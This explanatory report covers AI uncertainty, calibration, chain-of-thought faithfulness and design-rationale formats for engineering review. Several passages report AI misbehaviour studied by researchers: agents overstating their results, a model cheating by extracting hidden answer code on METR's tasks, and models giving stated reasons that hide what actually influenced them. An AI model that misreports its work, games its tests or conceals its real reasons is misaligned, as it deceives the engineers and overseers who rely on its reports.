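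Each search ran 100 times to design a surface that blocks a band of frequencies (band-stop) and 100 times to design one that lets a band through (band-pass). A run succeeded if the final design's transmission, computed with an accurate solver, was within 0.1 of the target on average.

| Search method | Band-stop success | Band-pass success | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate only, standard search | 10% | 0% | 35 s |
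| Surrogate only, no shared best design | 28% | 99% | 36 s |
| Physics measure, no solver checks | 23% | 96% | 108 s |
| Ensemble, no solver checks | 24% | 99% | 390 s |
| Physics measure with solver checks | 45% | 100% | 158 s |
| Ensemble with solver checks | 52% | 100% | 444 s |
| Solver for every design | 79% | 100% | 1,419 s |

In the standard search, all candidates move towards the best design found so far. If the surrogate has overrated that design, they all converge on a design that is worse than predicted. Removing this shared target raised band-pass success from 0% to 99% without using any estimate of uncertainty.

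On the harder band-stop target, the uncertainty measures helped only when the search also ran the solver on one design in each round and used the results to decide where to look next. No method in the comparison used the same solver checks without an uncertainty measure, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the gain. The abstract describes a rise in success from under 10% to over 50%, but on the band-stop target only the ensemble passed 50%. The physics measure reached 45% and was about nine times faster than using the solver throughout.

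The physics measure can also miss errors, since a prediction can satisfy both equations and still be wrong. Its advantage for a reviewer is that a warning such as "the predicted field is not continuous" suggests a specific engineering fault, unlike a warning that ten networks disagree.

### What people do with stated uncertainty

An interval is useful to an engineer if it changes what she does. If a surrogate predicts a deflection of 4.2 mm with an interval from 4.0 to 4.4 mm, the design meets a 5 mm limit as far as the surrogate's error is concerned. If the interval runs from 3.2 to 5.2 mm, the deflection could exceed the limit, so she needs a full simulation. Experiments show that people often react to stated uncertainty in less useful ways.

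In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), specialists reported less confidence in their decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty. Their confidence was not significantly related to their performance, so the drop does not show that their decisions got worse. Earlier studies had found that uncertainty intervals raised confidence. The effect may depend on the users and the display.

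The position of the warning matters too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on language-model answers. Marking uncertain words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more overall. Showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, or of each relationship it stated, made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking each relationship also led people to click fewer links and make fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the marks as a substitute for checking, which would be a bad habit in a design review.

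Putting an AI's doubt into words has had mixed results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept an answer, but no more accurate. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), an experiment with medical questions, found that first-person doubt reduced agreement with the AI and improved accuracy. Hedging can help only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. In one study described in the 2026 paper, people struggled with the same cases on which the AI had low confidence, so knowing about its doubt did not help them decide.

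A *prediction set* is the equivalent of an interval for a choice between options, such as a list of materials that will contain the best one 90% of the time. A short list narrows the engineer's work, and a long one means the tool is uncertain. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against generalizing from any single experiment about which coverage level (90% in this example) works best for people, because they may use the sets differently for different decisions.

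### How well do language models know when they are wrong?

A language model will give a percentage when a user asks how sure it is. The percentage is well *calibrated* if the model is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and likewise at other levels. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When they guessed a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34% chance of being right, but the true chance was about 10%.

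Newer models show the same pattern. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98% confidence on a simple chart-reading quiz and was right 97% of the time. On questions that required searching through financial documents, it still stated about 98% confidence but was right only 79% to 83% of the time. This was a small test by one company, and some of its conclusions depend on how strictly the answers are graded.

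On very hard problems, a model's stated confidence can far exceed its success rate. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 suitable problems, it gave itself an average chance of 62% and solved nine, or 10%. Because the model chose the problems by its own estimates, the optimiser's curse may explain part of the gap. The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, since the model solved 24% of those it had rated at 75% or more and 7% of the others. An engineer with several AI proposals might reasonably use such estimates to decide which to test first, but she should not use them in a safety calculation.

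Even the ranking may fail on other tasks. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models had to work out an author's age from written answers. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong.

Models also differ greatly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability of being right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.24 if it always states 60%, and 0.33 if it always states 90%. On four-choice questions, guessing at random and stating 25% scores 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103, about the same as a human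 volunteer's 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as the Pro, scored 0.367. The Brier score also rewards being right more often, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

How a user asks can make some difference to an AI's confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some AI agents predicted a 77% success rate but completed only 22% of their tasks. Asking the agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best-calibrated predictions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) shows that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's. An engineer could therefore paste a recommended design into a new conversation as her own draft and ask what is wrong with it.

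She could also request the design several times in separate conversations and count how often the answers agree. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compared measures of confidence in small models that answer questions about images. When the models reasoned step by step, the probabilities they assigned to the words of their answers became a worse guide to correctness. A model has already reached its answer in its reasoning before writing it out, so the answer looks almost certain even if the reasoning was wrong. Agreement across ten separate attempts remained a reliable guide, though it would not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, such as leaving out the same load.

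None of these tests used engineering designs, so a firm that wants to rely on a tool's stated confidence needs its own record of how often the tool is right. Twenty cases may be too few. If 16 of 20 recommendations with a stated confidence of 90% turn out to be right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, so the tool may be well calibrated. If 80 of 100 are right, the range is 71% to 87%, which excludes 90%, so the tool is overconfident. The firm should also test some of the recommendations that its engineers rejected, because a record of only accepted designs leaves out many of the tool's worst mistakes.

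## Do a language model's stated reasons match how it reached its answer?

A language model's stated reasons do not reliably match how it reached its answer. In many experiments, researchers planted something that changed a model's answer, and the model's stated reasons did not mention it. This matters more for statements about what the model did, such as which alternatives it compared, than for statements an engineer can check herself, such as how far a beam sags.

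Suppose the engineer asks a language model why it chose aluminium for the beam, and it replies that a steel bar of equal stiffness would weigh 68% more. That is true, and it is a good justification. But if the model chose aluminium because her message mentioned an aluminium supplier, the reply is a false explanation of how the model reached its answer.

### Why a fluent reason can be unfaithful

A language model produces an explanation the way it produces any other text, by repeatedly predicting the next token. Nothing in this process requires the explanation to be based on a record of the computation that produced the answer.

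Many models now write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. This text, called a *chain of thought* or reasoning trace, can influence the answer, but developers often don't train it to be accurate. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the published training method for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, rewards correct answers in the right format, regardless of the content of the reasoning. This kind of training favours any text that leads to a correct answer, whether or not the steps are sound.

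Researchers can sometimes trace the computation inside a model, but the work is slow and covers only a few examples at a time. In most tests, they therefore change part of the model's input and observe what happens to its answer and stated reasons.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the standard test in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added a bias to the prompt, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The bias shifted the models' answers but didn't appear in their written reasoning.

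In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind on reasoning models, using six types of hint in multiple-choice exam questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time (both models date from early 2025). Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily more faithful.

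Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did. The exact figures are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

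A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Some of that gap may exist because final answers are usually summaries. But many commercial tools hide the full trace, so their users see only the final answer, which is less likely to mention the hint.

Hints that suggested the user's preferred answer had one of the lowest scores, 53.9%. Engineers often give such hints, for example by writing "I was thinking of steel". Suppose an engineer choosing between two materials is right 80% of the time, and so is the tool. If they judge independently, they agree in 68 cases out of 100, and the choice is right in 64 of those, or 94%. If the tool follows her suggestion, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time. The tool's stated reasons could look equally convincing in both situations. She can avoid the problem by leaving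 her preference out of the request.

### Is a missing hint proof of unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model's answer comes from many operations across a network, so any short account leaves most of them out. Many of the traces that hint tests labeled unfaithful passed other tests of faithfulness, more than half of them in some models. Giving models more computation when they answered raised the rate at which they mentioned hints to as much as 90% in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that leaving out a hint doesn't prove a trace is unfaithful, though they don't claim that all traces are faithful.

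Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, but they too recommend using traces for communication and monitoring. They object to treating a trace as a sufficient explanation without further verification.

The dispute makes little difference to a design review. If the engineer's remark about steel decided the material and the explanation leaves the remark out, she can't learn from the explanation that her remark decided the choice, whether researchers call the explanation unfaithful or incomplete.

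### Inserting a reason into the trace

Hint tests show that a trace can leave out an influence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the influence is in the trace. The researchers asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. The sentence gave either an extreme reason, hatred of humans, or a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The researchers then asked the model why it had left Einstein out.

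Without an inserted reason, the expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists. With one, the results were:

| Model | Inserted reason | Item still listed | Model gave the inserted reason when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 44% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 8% | 1% |
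| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 14% | 14% |

The sentences inserted into these traces clearly affected the answers, but when asked why they chose an answer, the models usually gave some other reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

The last column may understate how often the models gave the real reason. The paper describes asking the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but it reports 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every list with an inserted reason. If the percentages include lists that still contained the item, DeepSeek-R1 could have given the real reason for as many as 63% of the lists that left it out, rather than 35%. Its rate for extreme reasons would rise only from 5% to about 7%.

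The extreme reasons are artificial, so the plausible ones are more relevant to engineering. A model might misread a document, write in its trace that the client has had trouble with rust, and reject steel. If its later explanation mentions only weight, an engineer who knows that the client has never had trouble with rust can't correct the mistake.

Where an instruction appears may also affect how a model explains its answer. In a small case study, the model attributed the omission to the user's request when the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message.

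### Altering a step

If a model's written steps determine its answer, changing a step should change the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. The table shows how often the error led to a wrong final answer:

| Model | School maths | Exam questions | Hard reasoning tasks |
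|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

On easy problems, the models usually reached the right answer despite the altered step. On harder ones, Gemma and Llama followed the error much more often. The kind of alteration mattered less than the difficulty. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers or arithmetic operations, the rate at which Gemma followed the error rose from 3.9% on school maths to 64.5% on hard multi-step arithmetic.

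The 40.9% figure for hard reasoning is probably too high, because the automatic scoring sometimes marked right answers as wrong. In a random sample, human annotators found that errors had spread in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, 15% of the exam questions and none of the school maths. The three task types ranked in the same order as under automatic scoring, but the differences between them were smaller.

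The DeepSeek model rarely followed errors, possibly because it was trained to check its work. All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and Jia and Mu tested no model with 70 billion parameters or more.

The beam is probably an easy problem for a current model. If the pattern holds for larger models, a neat derivation of 58.1 mm may show little about where the number came from. On a hard problem, the written steps and any errors in them matter more. An agent that designs a thrust chamber reads figures from several programs, and one wrong figure could carry through to the final design.

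### The last line often wins

Many earlier studies gave a model a complete chain of reasoning with some steps corrupted, then asked for the answer. If accuracy fell, researchers concluded that the corrupted steps were important to the computation. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that such tests can simply measure copying, because the chains in common maths benchmarks end with a line such as "The answer is 24", which small models often just repeat.

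With Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupting the last third of the chain lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed only the answer line, the same corruption lowered it by 4 points, a 19-fold reduction. Garcia also combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong answer lines:

| Reasoning | Answer line | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
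| Wrong | Right | 95% | 99% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

The answer line influenced the models' answers far more than the reasoning above it did, but this effect weakened in larger models. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer line, Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed the line 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so only 1% of the time.

Garcia proposes that future studies, as controls, ask the question without any chain, record where the chain states its answer, and corrupt each part of the chain in turn. The criticism applies less to Jia and Mu, who deleted everything after the altered step, including the original answer line. Some of their alterations stated a wrong answer outright, which could have had a similar effect. But the steep rise on hard arithmetic came from changed numbers and operations, so answer copying is unlikely to explain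 all of their results.

An engineer would be wise to delete the final figure from a calculation before asking a small model to recheck it. Otherwise the model may return that figure, such as "58.1 mm", because it is the last number on the page.

### Right answers with wrong working

A trace can also fail as a justification, because its steps don't lead to the answer. This is hard to measure in ordinary language, so Puduppully and colleagues used artificial school maths problems in which a program knows exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained small models from scratch on correct working for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones:

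| Operations | Correct answers out of 4,096 | Share of those with invalid working |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% |

On the hardest problems, just over half of the invalid traces contained no arithmetic or formatting error. Nearly all of these used the wrong quantity in at least one step but still reached the correct final answer.

The beam shows how this can happen. In a square bar the width and height are equal, so a derivation that cubes the width instead of the height still gives 5 mm. If another engineer reuses that derivation for a bar 40 mm wide and 80 mm high, it predicts that the tip will sink by 11.2 mm, when the true figure is 2.8 mm. If she turns the bar on its side, the derivation predicts 2.8 mm but the tip sinks by 11.2 mm. Rechecking the arithmetic for the square bar would not have revealed the mistake.

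In another test, Puduppully and colleagues trained models on working copied from unrelated problems. These models correctly answered 82% of problems with up to 15 operations, although none of their working was valid. A model trained to give only the answer scored 88%, so the irrelevant working did not help. Correct working helped on longer problems. At 20 operations, models trained on it answered 83% correctly, compared with 18% for models trained without working.

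These models had only 124 million parameters, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating to leading systems. They also measured whether the working was valid, not whether it was faithful. Still, the models' working became unreliable as the problems moved beyond their training, even though they had learned only from correct examples and had no incentive to hide anything. A firm that finds a tool's working sound on routine brackets shouldn't assume it will be sound on an unusual one.

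### Writing reasons for somebody else's decision

Engineers sometimes ask a language model to write the rationale for a decision already made by people. That rationale can be a useful justification, but it can't explain how the model reached the decision, because the model didn't make the decision.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, tested this on 100 decisions about how to organise software, drawn from Stack Overflow and GitHub. They gave each model the problem and the chosen solution, asked for the reasons, and compared these with the arguments experts had given in the original discussions. *Recall* is the share of the experts' arguments that the model also gave, and *precision* is the share of the model's arguments that the experts had given.

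| | Plain request | Step-by-step request | Five cooperating agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments per rationale | 4.6 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Recall | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Precision | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Helpful arguments the experts had not given | 64% | 69% | 68% |
| Arguments of uncertain correctness | 4.9% | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Misleading arguments | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.6% |

The precision is low partly because the experts gave only about two arguments per decision. A model that gave both of them and three other good ones would score just 0.4. Zhou and colleagues judged most of the extra arguments correct and helpful, but by their definition a helpful argument need not be an important reason for the decision. A reader may therefore have to find two decisive reasons in a list of five or six.

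The share of misleading arguments is small, but each rationale contains several arguments. A plain request produced about one misleading argument for every seven rationales. The agents, which included a reviewer, reduced this to one for every twelve.

Only 16% of the rationales from plain requests discussed any weakness in the decision. In one case, GPT-3.5 wrote that running parts of a program as separate processes would use the computer's resources more efficiently, but did not mention the overhead of passing data between them. When the researchers asked for disadvantages, the model included that overhead and reached a more accurate conclusion.

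The models also lacked information about the projects. In a discussion about using Debian as an operating system, the human experts considered the time developers would lose switching from other systems. The models' rationales typically lacked such arguments from experience. An engineer may likewise choose a bolt because the workshop already stocks it, and a model can't give that reason unless someone gives it that information.

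The models in this test are now very old: GPT-3.5, a 2023 version of GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Current models may well do better, but newer studies provide little direct evidence about these models' rationales. In *From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures* (2026), experts rate software designs without knowing which came from AI, but they don't rate the reasons for the designs. *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (2026) notes that AI-generated design decisions often lack explicit supporting evidence and still need expert review. According to *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026), the quality of a model's help depends strongly on the constraints and project context it receives, which fits the Debian example.

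### Reports that overstate the results

Much newer models can also misreport how well their own work turned out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents had to invent a method for training language models that would match a recent human invention they had not seen. The agents could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement.

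The agents' write-ups overstated these results. The article's title is a question, and its subtitle is the answer, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Epoch AI compared the agents with only one human invention, so the test can't show how often models exaggerate. But an engineer might receive a similar write-up from a design agent, with a recommended method and a report on how well it performed. Epoch AI could recognise the exaggeration because it had its own measure of success. An engineer who reads that a new bracket is 40% lighter than the old one needs to know the old one's mass and confirm that both brackets meet the same limits.

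### What an engineer can check for herself

A rationale from a language model usually mixes statements about the design with statements about the model's own process. An engineer can check the first kind without knowing anything about the model:

| Statement about the beam | Possible check |
|---|---|
| "The tip sinks by 5.0 mm." | Recalculate it |
| "The alloy has a stiffness of 70 GPa." | Look it up in the supplier's data sheet |
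| "The bar holds 1,000 N." | Hang the load from it |
| "I compared aluminium with steel." | Read the record of the calculations the tool ran |
| "I chose aluminium because it is lighter." | Change the densities and see whether the choice changes |

If the recalculated deflection is 5.0 mm, the statement is correct even if the model guessed it. But the last two statements in the table are true only if they are faithful. To check them, the engineer needs a record that the model didn't write, or an experiment on the model.

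Recalculation can also expose a false statement about the process. In the earlier example of 100 recommendations, the engineer missed the misreported loads because she checked only the printed figure. Suppose the system prints a load of 1,000 N but sized the beam for 800 N, and so recommends a bar 55 mm thick. If she recalculates the deflection under 1,000 N, she gets about 6.2 mm and knows something is wrong, but not yet what.

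Engineers have to check an AI tool's work independently of the tool. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated on its software tasks in the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A passing score obtained that way doesn't show that the work is sound. An engineer should therefore run the final analysis herself, starting from the original specification and using files that the agent couldn't change.

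### What these checks miss

A rationale can leave out a better design even if every statement in it is true. The specification for the beam lists only aluminium and steel. A solid magnesium bar with a 65 mm side would also meet both limits, and at about 7.3 kg it would be a fifth lighter than the aluminium one. Cost or corrosion may be good reasons to avoid magnesium, but an engineer can't learn whether anyone considered it by confirming that aluminium beats steel. She has to look for omitted alternatives herself or ask someone who hasn't seen the recommendation.

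A sound justification for one design also doesn't show how the tool will behave on the next. Suppose the model recommends a 60 mm bar, with the explanation that the extra thickness allows for heavier visitors. The engineer recalculates the deflection, gets 4.4 mm and sensibly accepts the bar. But the model may have recommended 60 mm only because a catalogue page in the prompt listed that size. If she relies on the explanation, she will expect the tool to allow for heavier visitors next time, but without the catalogue page it may return a bar with no margin.

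## What should a rationale contain, and how should it be presented?

A good rationale states the requirement, the choice, the alternatives, the evidence and the assumptions separately, because an engineer has to check each in a different way. Presentation can also affect which advice people accept. In experiments, people accepted fewer of an AI's mistakes when they had to weigh the evidence themselves or think before seeing its answer, but they also seem to have accepted less of its good advice.

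### Three formats for recording reasons

In an *issue-based information system* (IBIS), designers record a decision as issues, positions and arguments. An issue is a question they have to settle, a position is a possible answer, and an argument supports or opposes a position. For the beam:

- Issue: What should the bar be made of?
  - Position: aluminium
    - For: it is 6.2 kg lighter than steel.
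    - Against: it has to be 14 mm thicker.
  - Position: steel
    - For: it costs less per kilogram.
    - Against: it can rust.

Any argument can lead to a new issue, such as whether the bar has to fit a slot, so the record branches. Rolls-Royce has used an editor based on IBIS to diagnose engineering problems. IBIS preserves a discussion well, including ideas the team did not use, but a reader may have to follow many branches to learn why the team chose aluminium.

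*Questions, options and criteria* (QOC) compares the options against the same criteria. For the question "What should the bar be made of?", the record might be:

| Criterion | Option: aluminium | Option: steel |
|---|---|---|
| Low mass | 9.1 kg | 15.3 kg |
| Small cross-section | 58.1 mm | 44.2 mm |
| Low stress | 31 MPa | 70 MPa |

Gaps are easy to see in a QOC table. If nobody has worked out the stress in the steel bar, the table has an empty cell, whereas an IBIS record would have one fewer argument. Designers draw up a QOC record alongside the design to show why the result is reasonable, so it doesn't preserve the order in which they had their ideas. The table also doesn't rank the criteria, so someone has to add that low mass matters most here.

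*Feature, specification and evidence* (FSE) fits into an ordinary written report: "The bar has a 60 mm side (feature) so that its tip sinks by no more than 5 mm under 1,000 N (specification). The deflection formula gives 4.4 mm (evidence)." This is quick to write and check. But the example doesn't say that the bar is steel, and it leaves out the alternatives and trade-offs, which the standard definition of design rationale includes. The researchers who proposed FSE acknowledge this gap.

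They derived the format from what engineers already write. They read 28 final reports by student design teams, 846 pages in all, and marked the passages that explained a decision. In the passages they judged clear, the writers had linked a feature to a specification and to evidence. In the incomplete ones, at least one of the three was missing. They then checked the pattern on five industry reports, on projects such as particle detectors:

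| Reports | Clear passages | Incomplete passages | Share clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 student reports | 109 | 115 | 49% |
| 5 industry reports | 86 | 207 | 29% |

The professionals' reasons may have been just as strong. Their reports often relied on an industry standard or referred the reader to a chart, which may be enough for an expert. The researchers also used their own judgment to decide which passages were clear before looking for what those passages had in common. FSE therefore describes what the researchers considered good technical writing, and we can't tell from the reports whether such passages help readers make better decisions.

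### Do structured rationales help?

*Evaluating Design Rationale*, by Mirabito, Liu and Goucher-Lambert, compared rationales written in the FSE format with unstructured ones. They had a GPT model write 2,250 rationales, and two raters scored 512 of them on five dimensions of quality. The structured rationales scored higher on all five. A later article from the same study, *Characterizing Design Rationales Using Computational Linguistics and Human Evaluations*, describes models that predict the raters' scores from the wording, so that software can grade rationales in bulk.

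The raters judged the quality of the text, and the researchers left the text's effect on design decisions to future work. A rationale can have all three parts and still be wrong: "The bar has a 50 mm side so that its tip sinks by no more than 5 mm. A stress analysis gives 48 MPa, less than half the limit." The stress figure is correct, but it supports a different requirement, and the tip of this bar sinks by 9.1 mm. Software that grades the wording might well give this rationale a high score, and a tool trained to earn high scores could learn to write more rationales like it.

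*Integrating Evidence into the Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Love, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) argues that explanations in construction need credible, traceable evidence, which current tools often lack. In a hypothetical example, a site supervisor's software predicts a 72% chance of a serious incident. It estimates that the risk would fall to 28% if the share of inexperienced workers dropped from 40% to below 20% and scaffolding inspections became twice as frequent.

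That explanation is clear and practical, but its only evidence is a pattern in past projects. Sites with many inexperienced workers may also have rushed schedules, which replacing the workers would not fix. An evidence line such as "the model predicts 28%" should therefore also include the basis for the prediction and whether anyone has tried the change and measured the result.

### Why engineers seldom record their reasons

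Recording reasons takes time, and the engineer who does it seldom benefits, since the reader is usually a colleague, perhaps years later. Formats that can express more also take more work to fill in, and designers have been very reluctant to annotate their designs. Recording is especially hard for physical products. Software can log every change to a web page or a computer model of a part, but a real part may also go through sketches, cardboard mock-ups and metal prototypes. Companies that have adopted recording tools have relied heavily on orders from senior management.

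Automatic generation removes most of the work of writing a rationale. An optimiser can save every design it tries, with its mass, its deflection and any limit it failed to meet, a fuller record of alternatives than a person would write. A language model can then turn the record into readable prose or a QOC table.

The saved record and the prose are different kinds of evidence, however. If the log contains a calculation for a 44.2 mm steel bar, the optimiser tried that bar, but a language model writing the explanation afterwards may describe such a trial whether or not it happened.

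Making rationales easy to write can also shift the work to the reader. An engineer who reviews 40 brackets a week and spends three minutes on each one-page rationale needs two hours. If the tool writes ten pages per bracket, she needs 20 hours, so she will skim. The firm also loses a check it had when engineers wrote their own rationales, because an engineer who struggles to write down a reason may realise that she doesn't have one.

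### Evidence without a verdict

Most AI tools that explain themselves give a recommendation followed by a finished set of reasons for it. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, want language models to write these explanations in the terms of the user's profession. They separate "How did the algorithm decide?" from "Why does this make sense?", a distinction much like the one between explaining a model and justifying its output. To answer the second question, they favour plausibility in context over full algorithmic detail where appropriate.

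Giving an engineer a plausible explanation is reasonable if she can test it against the design, but if she can't, a plausible explanation is the kind most likely to mislead her. Meske and colleagues recognise that keeping such explanations faithful is a problem. Their proposal draws on theory and on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, but nobody has yet tested whether it improves people's decisions.

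*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) objects to starting with a recommendation. The paper describes two friends who give advice. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what the other person is thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against it. At a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

Miller calls Prudence's approach *evaluative AI*. The tool may narrow the choice to a few likely options, but it does not recommend one. The user chooses an option to examine, and the tool shows the evidence for and against it. A contrastive explanation instead gives reasons for the recommended option. "Steel is 6.2 kg heavier" is a good reason to prefer aluminium, but it omits that steel would fit a narrower slot. The QOC table for the beam includes both facts, so a tool could present that table without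 recommending an option.

The idea draws on research into expert decisions. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller describes, the trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested evaluative AI with 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The tool calculated how strongly each feature of a house supported each answer:

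weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this answer) / P(feature | the other answers)]

If 60% of high-priced houses and 15% of the others were well built, good construction would have a weight of log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of a high price. A negative weight would be evidence against a high price. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence about it, a second saw the same evidence but not the answer, and a third saw the evidence about all three answers.

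| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence with the answer hidden | Evidence about all three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time taken | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

People who saw the evidence about all three answers accepted far fewer wrong answers than those who saw a recommendation, and took no longer. They also rejected right answers somewhat more often.

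Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the tool is wrong. In this experiment it was wrong on half of the questions. If people behaved the same way with a better tool, showing all the evidence would, compared with giving a recommendation, lose about 7 right answers in every 100 cases where the tool was right and prevent about 21 mistaken agreements in every 100 where it was wrong. Even if all 21 became right answers, showing the evidence would make people less accurate overall once the tool was right more than about 76% of the time. An engineer might still prefer to see the evidence, because accepting a dangerous bracket is usually much worse than rejecting a sound one.

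The method also depends on good evidence. For one high-priced house, the evidence pointed strongly to "medium", and everyone who saw it chose "medium".

Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes it as suited to expert work in medicine, law and critical infrastructure. Both note that evaluative AI takes more mental effort, and Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

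An optimiser may consider thousands of brackets, whereas the question about each house's price had only three possible answers. Either the engineer has to suggest which brackets to examine or the tool has to choose a shortlist, and a good design left off the shortlist gets no evidence.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

A tool can also make users think before it shows them a recommendation, an approach known as *cognitive forcing*. Buçinca and colleagues tested it with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

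| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing helped people catch the AI's errors, but on the questions it got wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing did not significantly change overall performance. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that forcing lowered success from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

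The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a short wait. People who liked or trusted a version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so their opinions were not a reliable measure of which version worked. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved results on the full task, which also required choosing a good replacement, only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

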